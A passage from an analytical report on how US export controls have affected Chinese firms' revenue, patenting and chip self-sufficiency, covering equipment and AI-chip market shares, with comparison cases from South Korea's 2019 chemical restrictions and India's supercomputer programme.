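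*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025) reached a more optimistic result. It examined 46 companies that were already trading on Chinese stock exchanges when Washington put them on the Entity List. These companies filed more patents afterwards, and raised their R&D spending by roughly 195 to 248 million yuan a year compared with other companies. But they already spent much more on R&D, averaging 684 million yuan against 199 million for the rest. If both groups had raised R&D by 30 percent for reasons unrelated to the list, the first would have added 205 million yuan and the second 60 million. Statistical adjustments can reduce this problem, but with 46 companies they may not remove it.

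The financial damage is clearer than the effect on research. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) compared the accounts of 149 companies on the Entity List with those of similar unlisted companies between 2012 and 2024. They did the study, *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. On average, a listing cut revenue by 58 percent, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. The loss of revenue grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent by the fifth.

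Export controls restrict what a company can buy, so it isn't obvious why its sales would fall so much. Albertson and colleagues suggest that products made without American parts may be worse, buyers may avoid a company with legal trouble, or the company may be unable to make enough to fill its orders. Companies' ability to pay their debts did not change significantly, which suggests that listed companies shrink more often than they collapse. But the study includes only companies that kept reporting their finances for at least three years, so it can't show how many failed.

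SMIC has grown rapidly since Washington listed it in 2020, which seems to conflict with these losses. One reason for the difference is that the average Entity List company in the MITRE study was much smaller, with revenue of about 700 million yuan a year before it was listed, a tiny fraction of SMIC's. Many smaller companies on the list also did not have customers waiting, as SMIC did. The average is probably a good estimate of how a listing affects a medium-sized company, but not of how it affects the few large ones that have the most influence in Beijing.

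### Suppliers, customers and competitors

When an American supplier stops selling to a Chinese company, a Chinese supplier may take the order. Investors seem to expect this. Liu, Ruan and Zheng looked at share prices from five trading days before news of a listing to five days after. Chinese suppliers of the listed company gained 3.5 percent more than normally expected, and its American suppliers lost 2.7 percent.

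It is less certain whether the new business led the suppliers to innovate more. In the January 2025 draft of their study, Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that the direct suppliers' patents fell, and suggested that the suppliers had less reason to innovate once leading foreign competitors had gone. In a later version, presented at a conference, they reported that the suppliers' innovation rose, led by state-owned companies. The two versions measure patents differently, so the result may depend on the measure. The rise in share prices appears in both versions and is safer evidence of who gained.

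Liu and colleagues identified 1,321 Chinese companies that sold the controlled kinds of products to importers affected by the 2007 rule. These suppliers' patent applications related to those products rose by 361 percent compared with similar suppliers of the 18 dropped categories. Their R&D spending and other patents did not change significantly, so they seem to have moved existing research towards the restricted products.

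The 361 percent increase started from a very low base. A typical group of 100 suppliers had filed about two related applications a year, and the rule added about seven. Across all 1,321 suppliers, that comes to roughly 90 extra applications a year, which is a meaningful but modest increase.

The study's method of selecting suppliers is also a problem. Records of who sold to whom begin in 2014, so Liu and colleagues assumed that companies that were suppliers that year had also been suppliers earlier. Some may have won the business only because they had developed a substitute after 2007. Counting them as existing suppliers would overstate how much the rule encouraged innovation, because the sample would leave out companies that tried and failed to develop one.

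Evidence from patent citations is consistent with this. If chip patents often cite materials patents, materials are "upstream" of chips and chips are "downstream" of materials. Cao and colleagues found that when Entity List firms were important in a field, Chinese firms upstream of it filed modestly more patents and firms downstream filed fewer. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Upstream firms became more productive and their research more original, while the sanctioned firms and those downstream of them became less profitable and less innovative. Both studies used similar methods and the same Entity List, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent tests would be.

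The evidence on listed companies' competitors is mixed. Liu, Ruan and Zheng identified 491 unlisted companies that bought the same goods from the United States as a listed company. These companies filed more patents, spent more on R&D and became slightly more profitable. They could still buy American products, so they may have been preparing for a cutoff, as the insurance argument predicts, or taking customers from the weakened company. Beijing may also have paid for some of the extra research, since Li found that competitors of listed companies won more government contracts. Yet Cao and colleagues found that other Chinese firms in a listed company's main field of technology filed slightly fewer patents, and that the drop was larger among those with American research partners.

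### Why these results favour a self-sufficiency coalition

Taken together, the studies suggest that a restriction divides Chinese companies by their place in the supply chain.

| Company | What usually follows a restriction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| On the Entity List | Lower revenue, and fewer patents if it had American research partners | Albertson and colleagues; Cao and colleagues |
| Chinese supplier or upstream firm | Higher share price and more patents in restricted fields | Liu, Ruan and Zheng; Liu, Liu and colleagues; Han and colleagues |
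| Downstream firm | Fewer patents and lower profits | Cao and colleagues; Han and colleagues |
| Importer that loses a product | More patents and slightly lower sales | Liu, Liu and colleagues |

A company on the Entity List can lose money while self-sufficiency gains supporters, because its Chinese suppliers have new orders to protect and the company now needs those suppliers to improve. The most likely opponents of self-sufficiency are downstream firms, including companies that train AI models.

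The pattern depends on whether a Chinese supplier can fill the order. Companies that Washington targets quickly form ties with Chinese suppliers, but they also buy more from non-American firms, often in U.S.-allied countries, according to *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*, a digest by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Orders to those foreign firms don't help the Chinese coalition.

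None of these economists measured politics directly. They show which companies had a reason to support self-sufficiency, but not which ones lobbied for it. Pond's finding that sanctions lead to higher tariffs makes it plausible that profit leads to lobbying, but nobody has yet documented this for Chinese toolmakers or chip designers.

### Why more patents may not mean more independence

Most of these studies count patent applications, which companies may file to attract investors or please officials. Liu and colleagues also found an increase in granted patents, so the 2007 rule probably led to some real invention. But a granted patent doesn't prove that a company has a working substitute, because companies can patent chip designs that no Chinese factory can make.

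Han and colleagues used patent citations to measure how separately China and the United States innovate. They treated a sector as more "decoupled" the less often each country's patents cited the other's. Chinese companies in more decoupled sectors produced more patents but had lower profits, productivity and market value. Han and colleagues call this "reinventing the wheel", because engineers spend time developing what they could previously have bought or learned from abroad. American companies were largely unaffected.

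Redeveloping technology that already exists can still be worth the money as insurance against a cutoff, but patents and profits can then move in opposite directions. A coalition that depends on profitable companies will therefore need subsidies or protected markets for longer than one would expect from the patent figures.

Some companies have not reduced their dependence on foreign suppliers either. Xiong and Chen (2026), in *Has US-led blockade accelerated China's technical self-reliance?*, combined case studies with several years of data on Chinese high-technology firms. Patenting rose markedly after the American sanctions, but each patent added less to a firm's financial results than before, and the share of foreign companies among its suppliers did not fall. Leading firms remained most dependent in the upstream parts of the supply chain, where the sanctions were harshest. The delay between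 patenting an invention and selling a product could partly explain these results, since it may last years. Firms may also have replaced American suppliers with other foreign ones, which would not lower the foreign share.

Subsidies complicate every study of the period since 2018. If Washington lists a company and Beijing then subsidizes it, the company's extra patents reflect both decisions. Research on how the controls affected Chinese policy can reasonably count the subsidy as part of the effect, because the listing may have prompted it. But to learn whether losing American technology makes engineers more inventive, researchers should exclude the subsidy's effect, because the same money might have produced the same patents without a ban. The 2007 study comes closer to answering this second question, since private companies drove the result and the comparison group was subject to the same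 national policies.

The 2007 rule was also much milder than the controls imposed since October 2022. It required licences only for military uses, and the US government could approve trusted civilian buyers in advance. Some cautious exporters stopped selling, but others continued. The newer controls also block exports of the machines that companies would need to make substitutes, so the 2007 results are a poor guide to how well companies can innovate under them.

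The more recent studies don't fill this gap. Cao and colleagues' main estimates cover companies that joined the Entity List by 2019, and Hayakawa and Yang's data end in 2022. The MITRE study runs to 2024, but it requires three years of accounts after a listing, which excludes nearly all the companies Washington has added since the first big round of AI chip controls. Economists therefore have little firm-level evidence on how those controls have affected innovation.

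### Whose science do Chinese patents use?

Chinese inventors increasingly draw on Chinese research. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) measured this across 6.7 million invention patents. They translated the patents' titles and summaries into English, picked out scientific phrases, and searched for those phrases in earlier research papers from around the world. They assigned each paper to the country where its last-named author worked.

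In 2000, 1 percent of these links led to papers from China and 32 percent to papers from the United States. China overtook the United States in 2021, and by 2025 the Chinese share was 26 percent and the American share 17 percent. More than half of the links still led to neither country, so the growing use of Chinese science does not make Chinese innovation independent of the rest of the world.

China also led the United States in AI and semiconductor patents, and in patents from Huawei and 13 other leading companies and universities. The United States kept a small lead in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing.

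A Chinese paper may still build on an American idea, so Chen and Esposito also traced each phrase to the country where it first appeared in print. Among ideas more than ten years old, 41 percent came from the United States and 3 percent from China in 2025, and both shares had hardly changed since 2000. Among newer ideas, the Chinese share rose from 7 to 46 percent and the American share fell from 21 to 12 percent. Chinese inventors still rely on foreign science, but most of it is old and would be hard for any government to withdraw.

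A shared phrase doesn't prove that an inventor read a particular paper. The more papers a country publishes, the more phrases will match, even if inventors ignore the papers, so some of the increase must come from the growth of Chinese scientific publishing. Chen and Esposito reduced this problem by looking only at papers in leading journals, where China was still ahead, 27 percent to 22 percent.

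They conclude that restricting access to American science is losing its effect. This is a stronger argument against limits on research collaboration than against limits on chips and tools, because a factory needs more than science and can't replace a lithography machine with published research. We also can't infer from their figures that American controls caused the change. China had been catching up for two decades and passed the United States the year before the October 2022 controls, and Han and colleagues date the peak of China's dependence on American patents to about 2009.

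## Would China have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, and how far has it got?

China had been trying to make its own chips for more than a decade when Washington cut ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018. Its 2006 plan for science and technology called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and launched "mega projects" to achieve it. Supporters of the controls therefore argue that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. Critics agree that the policy came first, but argue that Chinese buyers largely ignored it until the controls gave them a reason to follow it.

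### Plans that came before the controls

In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study of the chipmaking equipment industry, Gregory Allen argues that the controls did not create China's drive to replace foreign tools. His main evidence is the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, which came out in September 2015, two and a half years before the ZTE ban. It set these goals:

- Before 2020, Chinese suppliers would provide half the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre production and half the 90-nanometre lithography machines.
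- Before 2025, they would provide 30 percent of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre production, and would make immersion lithography machines, the most advanced kind short of EUV.
- Before 2030, they would make EUV machines.

Beijing also funded these goals early. The Big Fund invested in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before Washington restricted equipment sales to China as a whole.

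Allen also argues that China progressed fastest where the United States imposed no controls. Chinese companies came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, and Naura makes machines for both solar cells and chips. In electric cars, Tesla trained Chinese suppliers that now also sell to its rivals, and its Shanghai factory buys more than 95 percent of its parts locally. For chips, he cites a 2024 Bernstein forecast that China would probably beat its targets for design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. He concludes that a technology's difficulty predicts China's progress better than whether it is under export controls.

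His figures on research spending support the same conclusion. Spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the controls, though growth slowed slightly after 2021. One explanation he offers is that the restrictions of 2018 to 2020 made Chinese officials and factories want domestic tools, but left toolmakers free to buy American parts and advice. The 2022 and 2023 controls cut off much of that help when enthusiasm for domestic tools was already close to its peak.

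### The case that controls supplied the customers

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell reach nearly the opposite conclusion, also for CSIS. They say that the Chinese government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips for decades, with disappointing results because foreign chips were generally better. The controls added the danger of losing foreign supplies. Buyers then began ordering what Chinese suppliers were planning to make, which subsidies alone had not achieved. In their account, the domestic market share of Chinese chipmaking tools rose from between 10 and 15 percent before the controls to 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025.

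Allen's paper contains one of the best examples for this argument. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain, and more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on this full time. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, so the company was acting on fear of a future one. Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese leaders and companies want domestic tools more, but he denies that this proves the tools arrived sooner, because wanting the tools doesn't make companies able to build them.

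### What the evidence can show about a world without controls

The early plans are strong evidence that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency, but weak evidence that Chinese companies would have bought domestic chips. Government funding and targets had only a small effect on what companies bought. The 2015 roadmap projected that Chinese producers would supply half the country's chips by 2020, but they supplied 16.6 percent, according to *Made in China 2025*, a staff paper for the USCC (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025).

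Allen illustrates his view with a thought experiment in which Washington offers to sell China nuclear submarines. China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own submarine programme, so selling wouldn't preserve the American lead. The example is convincing about the Chinese state, which is the only buyer of submarines in China. But chip factories and cloud companies also buy chips and chipmaking tools, and until recently they preferred foreign ones.

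China's solar cell and electric car industries succeeded without foreign controls to spur them, but they are a poor guide to chips. Rhodium Group's *Was MIC25 Successful* (2025) found that Chinese firms gained most in industries that needed a lot of capital, had large and often state-backed demand, or had no established global leader. In chipmaking equipment, companies such as ASML and Applied Materials were already entrenched, and Chinese factories had good reasons to stay with them.

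The slower growth in research spending is also weak evidence. A toolmaker that raises its research budget from 5 billion to 7 billion yuan has a lower growth rate (40 percent) than one that goes from 1 billion to 1.5 billion (50 percent), but it adds four times as much money. Allen's data also leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries and the lithography maker Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), because these companies don't publish such figures.

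YMTC's project shows why comparing tools that Washington restricted with tools it didn't can understate the total effect of the controls. If companies replace unrestricted tools because they fear new restrictions, the controls affect both groups.

Shivakumar and colleagues rely mainly on timing, which also has problems. The jump they cite, from 25 to 35 percent, came three years after the October 2022 controls, in the year when Beijing reportedly began requiring half the equipment in new factories to be Chinese. Before that, Chinese factories rushed to buy foreign tools. Allen found that the three largest American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. So the controls at first led Chinese factories to buy sooner from the foreign companies that Beijing wanted to replace.

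Longer data series don't show an obvious acceleration after 2022 in the domestic share of chipmaking equipment in China. The brokerage China Securities estimated that this share rose from 4.91 percent in 2018 to 19.92 percent in 2023, or about three percentage points a year, according to The Korea Times (2026). The research firm MIR, counting only the tools that form circuits on silicon, estimated that it rose from 10 percent in 2021 to 21 percent in 2025, a little under three points a year, according to 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速* (2026). The two firms use different methods and their periods overlap, so the comparison is rough. Neither series covers the years before the ZTE ban, which may have been the real turning point.

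Without export controls, Beijing would almost certainly have kept paying for domestic chips and tools, but Chinese companies would probably have been slower to buy them. Fear of a cutoff, which began with ZTE and Huawei, seems to have pushed them toward domestic suppliers before they lost much themselves. Later controls added to that fear but also took away parts and expertise that Chinese toolmakers needed.

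### The 70 percent target

China set out to meet 70 percent of its demand for chips by 2025 and reached about 30 percent, according to Shivakumar and colleagues. But Blaugher and colleagues trace the 70 percent figure to an economy-wide goal in Made in China 2025 for "core basic components and key basic materials". For chips, the roadmap gave only projections of the industry's growth, based on very optimistic assumptions.

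The 30 percent depends on the definition too. Goldman Sachs estimated that domestic suppliers met about 14 percent of Chinese demand by value in 2024, according to The Korea Times, while All About Industries' *Self-Sufficient China Aims to Meet 80% of Its Own Chip Needs* gives about 33 percent for the same year. Two choices can produce gaps of this size:

- **Number or value.** Chinese companies mostly make cheaper chips. If they sold 30 percent of all chips at an average of 40 percent of the foreign price, they would have about 15 percent of the market by value.
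- **Location or ownership.** TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025) expected factories in China to make $33.6 billion worth of chips in 2025, in a market of $183 billion. That is 18 percent, but it includes factories that foreign companies own.

A foreign-owned factory in China provides jobs and tax revenue but little protection against a cutoff, because its owner may have to obey another government. Ownership is therefore a more relevant measure than location for a coalition that wants self-sufficiency, and it gives a lower figure.

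The industry's leaders have not become more cautious since missing the target. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026) reports that 13 leading executives set a new goal in March 2026 of 80 percent self-sufficiency by 2030. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies aiming for more than 70 percent across the whole supply chain by 2028. Goldman Sachs expects about 37 percent by 2030.

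### Chipmaking equipment

Published estimates of the Chinese share of China's equipment market differ by a factor of two for the same year.

| Year | Share | Source of the estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.6% | CSIS (Allen) | Value of purchases by all customers in China |
| 2023 | 15% | Bernstein | Chinese toolmakers' share of the domestic market |
| 2023 | 19.92% | China Securities | Domestic share of equipment |
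| 2024 (third quarter) | 16% | Blaugher and colleagues | Self-sufficiency in equipment |
| 2024 | 25% | China Semiconductor Industry Association | Tools installed |
| 2025 | 35% | China Semiconductor Industry Association | Tools installed |
| 2025 | 21% | MIR | Value of purchases, circuit-forming tools only |

In *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, van Gerven (2026) traces the most widely quoted figure, 35 percent, to the industry association. The Korean newspaper report by 이 describes it as the share of all machines already in Chinese factories, but this is hard to believe. Suppose factories had 100 machines in 2024, 25 of them Chinese, and added 20 in 2025. To reach 35 percent, they would need 42 Chinese machines, so 17 of the 20 new ones would have to be Chinese. The figure is more likely the Chinese share of machines installed during the year.

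China has probably not met the original Made in China 2025 target of 30 percent, although Shivakumar and colleagues say that 35 percent exceeds it. The target in the roadmap covered equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre production, while the 35 percent covers equipment of every generation, and Chinese tools are concentrated in older generations. Blaugher and colleagues also judge that China is behind on the target.

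Foreign toolmakers' accounts can be used to check the Chinese statistics. According to 芯智讯, which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, five large Japanese toolmakers sold 12 percent less to China in the year to March 2026, their first such fall. The three that make circuit-forming tools sold 20 percent less. The Chinese market as a whole was almost unchanged in 2025 at $49 billion, so competitors must have taken some of those sales. Chinese factories were also still installing stockpiled tools, which could explain part of the fall.

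China's progress varies greatly by type of chipmaking tool. MIR puts Chinese firms' share of the domestic etching tool market at 37 percent in 2025, up from 10 percent in 2021. Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise of CSET put Chinese firms' worldwide share at 10.2 percent for etching and cleaning tools, 9.8 percent for deposition and only 0.2 percent for lithography. Even the strongest Chinese toolmakers still depend heavily on their home market.

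### The domestic share of AI chips

The best regular count of AI chips comes from the research firm IDC. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives its figures for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives those for the first half of 2026:

| Supplier | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
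| Nvidia | 2.2 million cards, 55% | 678,000, 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000, about 20% | 572,000, 28% |
| Alibaba's T-Head | 265,000, about 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000, about 3% | 5% |
| Baidu's Kunlunxin | 116,000, about 3% | 4% |

Chinese suppliers together had about 41 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026 the five largest had 47 percent, and smaller ones probably brought the total above half.

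Bernstein's estimates became less favourable to Nvidia. In December 2025 it put Nvidia's share for that year at about 54 percent, almost the same as IDC's figure, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). By the next month it estimated that Huawei was level with Nvidia (Li, in *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market*), and ABC News later reported Bernstein's 2025 estimate as about 40 percent for each.

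Judging by IDC's count, Nvidia's market share in 2026 will be much higher than the 8 percent Bernstein forecast, unless Bernstein leaves out many of the cards that IDC includes. Nvidia had shipped 678,000 cards by June. For those alone to be 8 percent of the year's market, suppliers would have to ship about 8.5 million cards in 2026, and they shipped only about 2 million in the first half.

It is also unclear which Nvidia products IDC counted. Beijing had banned the H20, and very few H200s had reached China by mid-July. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not break the figure down or say whether it included Nvidia's advanced B200 and B300. The total may include weaker cards that Washington still allows, smuggled ones, or both. The mix matters because IDC counts cards, and an H200 has more than six times the processing power of an H20.

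Market share can also rise because a competitor leaves. Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent between the first half of 2025, when they must have been about 1.2 million cards, and the first half of 2026. If Nvidia had shipped 1.2 million again and other suppliers had shipped as many as they actually did, Nvidia would have had 48 percent of the market and Huawei 23 percent. All suppliers together shipped about 2 million cards in the first half of 2026, the same rate as in 2025. Chinese chipmakers have so far roughly replaced the cards that Nvidia no longer sells, but total shipments have not grown, while demand is growing quickly.

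### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, compared the two companies' published plans. Nvidia's best chip was then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expected it to be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. He then multiplied each company's chips by their power, using two assumptions about Huawei's production. The higher one gives these results:

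| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's AI chips | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia's AI chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, by number | 18% | 30% | 40% |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, by computing power | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei could more than double the number of chips it makes relative to Nvidia and still fall further behind in total computing power, because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster.

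McGuire's lower assumption was 400,000 Huawei chips in 2025, and IDC's later count was twice that. In 2026 Huawei shipped 572,000 in six months, a pace slightly above his lower assumption of one million for the year and well below his higher one. Huawei has also brought forward its next training chip since he wrote, so the gap in quality may grow more slowly than he expected. Even under his higher assumption, Huawei would have a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power.

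Some of Huawei's shipments probably contain chiplets that TSMC made in Taiwan. McGuire puts the total at nearly three million in 2023 and 2024. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so this stock could have supplied more than a million chips. Huawei's newer 950 chips are less powerful than the 910C, which McGuire suggests may be because SMIC struggles to make the older design in volume.

SMIC is still at seven nanometres, a generation that Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. Blaugher and colleagues say SMIC's older lithography machines produce too low a share of working chips to be a practical way of meeting all of China's demand. The 13 executives' plan for 2030 includes a domestic seven-nanometre production line, which suggests the existing lines still depend on foreign tools.

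### Memory and lithography

High-bandwidth memory limited Huawei's output as much as factory space did. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that in 2025 Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million dies but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked memory. IDC's count of 812,000 suggests that Huawei found far more memory than SemiAnalysis expected, perhaps from stockpiles and the grey market, neither of which is a domestic substitute. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that YMTC, which makes storage memory, plans to buy mostly Chinese tools but still needs foreign ones for its most advanced products.

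Lithography remains the weakest part of China's chip supply chain. SMEE says that more than 90 percent of the key components in its newest chipmaking machines come from Chinese suppliers, and that the machines are moving into volume production (DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026)). If so, Washington would find it hard to cut off SMEE's supplies. But a machine made almost entirely from Chinese parts can still be several generations behind ASML's, and factories will have to show that it works reliably.

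Scientists at a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have reportedly gone further and built an EUV machine. Shivakumar and colleagues say a team of former ASML engineers assembled it with second-hand parts from older ASML machines. This would be remarkable engineering, and it gives advocates of self-sufficiency a powerful argument for more money. It isn't yet a substitute for ASML's machines, because China can't equip its factories with second-hand parts from the company it wants to replace. In September 2026 Yu Chengdong said China still relied on older machines, which suggests the prototype had not changed what factories could make.

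### Why support can grow while the products lag

With Nvidia absent, Huawei and Cambricon can sell everything they make at high prices as long as demand exceeds supply, even if their chips are several years behind. The gap with Nvidia mostly hurts their customers, because the companies' profits, and the jobs and tax revenue that local officials value, depend on sales in China.

Advocates of self-sufficiency can also use a lag in Chinese chips to win a larger budget, by blaming the ban. If the chips improve, they can say the policy works. Opponents would need evidence of how Chinese companies would have done with reliable foreign supplies, and U.S. export controls have made that evidence impossible to get.

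Toolmakers have had a harder time, because their customers can compare machines on a production line and often still have a choice. In May 2026 SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, and AMEC's chief executive, Gerald Yin, together urged Chinese factories on state television to give domestic tools more trial time in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking*. Their appeal suggests that the controls had not brought toolmakers all the customers they wanted. The coalition behind domestic tools is strong enough to get national airtime and win a quota for new factories, but some engineers still don't trust the machines.

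A chip shortage both strengthens producers and angers buyers, so its effect on policy depends on which group Beijing listens to. McGuire thought the shortage was so severe that Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic, but Beijing went on to ration the H200 too. So far, Beijing has not opened the market despite the shortage.

The shortage could do more damage if it turned members of the coalition against each other. Huawei, Cambricon and the cloud companies' chip units already compete for the same factory lines and memory. Rules that force data centres to buy Chinese chips don't help a designer that can't get its chips made, so it has more reason to lobby for a larger share of SMIC's output, or for foreign memory and tools, than for more guaranteed customers.

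## What did technology bans do in South Korea, India, Russia and Iran?

It is impossible to observe how China would have acted without US restrictions, but other countries that lost access to foreign technology offer a comparison. Japan tightened controls on exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019. The United States withheld supercomputers from India in the 1980s, and Western governments have cut Russia and Iran off from much of what they used to buy. In all four countries, the restrictions gave some domestic group a reason to want homegrown technology. The groups differed in what they could make and in whether buyers stayed with them when foreign products came back.

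### South Korea: one lost chemical and a large scare

On July 1, 2019, Japan announced that its companies would need a separate licence for each contract to supply South Korea with any of three chemicals: hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean silicon; photoresist, which they use to print circuit patterns on it; and fluorinated polyimide, which goes into flexible displays. In August, Japan also took South Korea off its list of preferred trading partners, according to EY (2019).

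Japanese officials said that South Korea had handled goods with military uses carelessly. News media mostly saw the export controls as retaliation for South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate victims of wartime forced labour. South Korea had a great deal to lose because chips made up about a fifth of its exports.

Most of the trade continued. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, estimated that the new rule cut Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea by 96.8 percent, but found no similar fall for the other two chemicals. Japan had quickly granted permits for those, according to a Nikkei report summarised in Asia Business Daily's *Export Restrictions Backfire on Japanese Companies*. In December 2019, Japan again let companies ship up to three years' worth of photoresist on one licence, Shilov (2019)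 reported in *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*.

The South Korean government nevertheless treated all three chemicals as a danger. It subsidized domestic production and corporate research, and extended the effort to chipmaking equipment. The main commercial winners were chemical companies such as Dongjin Semichem, SoulBrain and Samyang NC Chem, according to SemiMedia (2025). The trade statistics in Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* show how far dependence on Japan had fallen after three years:

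| Chemical | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32.2% | 7.7% |
| Photoresist | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 42.9% | 33.3% |

Import shares are a poor measure of self-sufficiency. If South Korea imports 100 units of photoresist, 88 of them from Japan, and its own factories then replace 30 of those 88, Japan's share of imports falls only to 58 out of 70, or 83 percent, although South Korea now buys about a third less from Japan. The share can also fall with no increase in domestic production, if buyers switch to other foreign suppliers. Makioka and Zhang found considerable switching of this kind, to suppliers in Belgium, Taiwan and the United States.

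Photoresist is the more interesting case politically, because South Korean chipmakers never lost access to it. Their imports from Japan even rose by 33.8 percent in the first five months of 2020, according to Asia Business Daily's *A Wake-Up Call for Accelerated Localization*, perhaps because they were building up stocks. In June 2022, Nikkei judged that South Korea's efforts to replace Japanese materials had stalled (Asia Business Daily's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*). Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, yet SemiMedia puts its share of South Korea's photoresist imports at 65.4 percent in 2024, down from 93.2 percent in 2018. SemiMedia's 2018 figure is about five points higher than Makioka and Zhang's, so the further fall after 2022 was probably real and not a result of comparing the two sources.

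South Korean companies therefore kept replacing a product they could freely buy. The insurance argument predicts this, though the government's subsidies must have helped. The new suppliers also had demanding customers. Samsung and SK Hynix sell most of their chips abroad and would lose business if a bad batch of chemicals ruined the chips, so a South Korean supplier had to match the Japanese product to win an order.

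The dispute also hurt Japan. Stella Chemifa, a Japanese maker of hydrogen fluoride, shipped 26 percent less to chip and display makers in the year to March 2020. Such losses help explain why companies in a supplier country may want such rules lifted.

### India: a computer programme built on foreign chips

In the mid-1980s, India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The United States refused, so in 1988 India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build its own, according to C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India* slides.

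In December 1986, American and Indian negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards for one $15 million computer, although India wanted at least two, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. Washington sold India a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, on strict conditions and under American guard until 1994, but the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore failed to get one. Cray later built a $10 million supercomputer for the institute, but officials in Washington argued for two years over how to keep it from being used to design nuclear weapons. India withdrew from the deal in December 1992, as Auerbach (1993) reported in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*.

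The refusals didn't start Indian supercomputing either. According to a promotional article on C-DAC in the magazine Frontline, four state bodies working on aircraft, telecoms, atomic energy and defence already had supercomputing projects when C-DAC began. The article attributes C-DAC's project, the fifth, to national pride, in the spirit of "If they won't sell it, we'll make it". C-DAC had no parent laboratory to buy its computers, so it had to find customers.

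C-DAC's first budget was 320 million rupees over three years. Its engineers linked as many as 256 ordinary processors and divided each problem among them, which avoided the hardest part of Cray's work, building a few extremely fast processors. The first machine, the PARAM 8000, was ready in July 1991. By early 1993 C-DAC had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany, who paid about $350,000 for a PARAM when a basic Cray cost $10 million.

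Americans then had much the same argument they now have about Nvidia and Huawei. Lisa Kjaer of Cray told Auerbach that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the policy was vindicated because India had to build its own computer, which was less dangerous than a Cray. Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had ordered, but users had to adapt their own programs to it. An engineer who had helped move a weather model onto the PARAM, and had since joined Cray's parent company, said that it "did not give exact results". C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, replied that the program had been written for a Cray.

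By 1996 the United States had relaxed its restrictions, and Indian buyers could choose between American and Indian supercomputers. Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* (1996) found that several wanted American ones. India's main atomic research centre was planning to buy a Cray although it had built its own supercomputers, and the weather centre reportedly wanted a newer Cray. The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998) reported that Digital Equipment, another American company, shipped a supercomputer in 1996 to the Bangalore institute that had failed to get its Cray.

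Bhatkar objected to opening the market, pointing out that Europe used its own machines and that Japanese companies couldn't compete freely in the United States. By then C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs and was losing engineers to Cray's parent company. The protection-rent argument predicts both Bhatkar's lobbying and the buyers' return to Cray. One former C-DAC scientist also made the insurance argument, fearing that the laboratories would neglect their own work once they had Crays and that Washington would then cut them off again.

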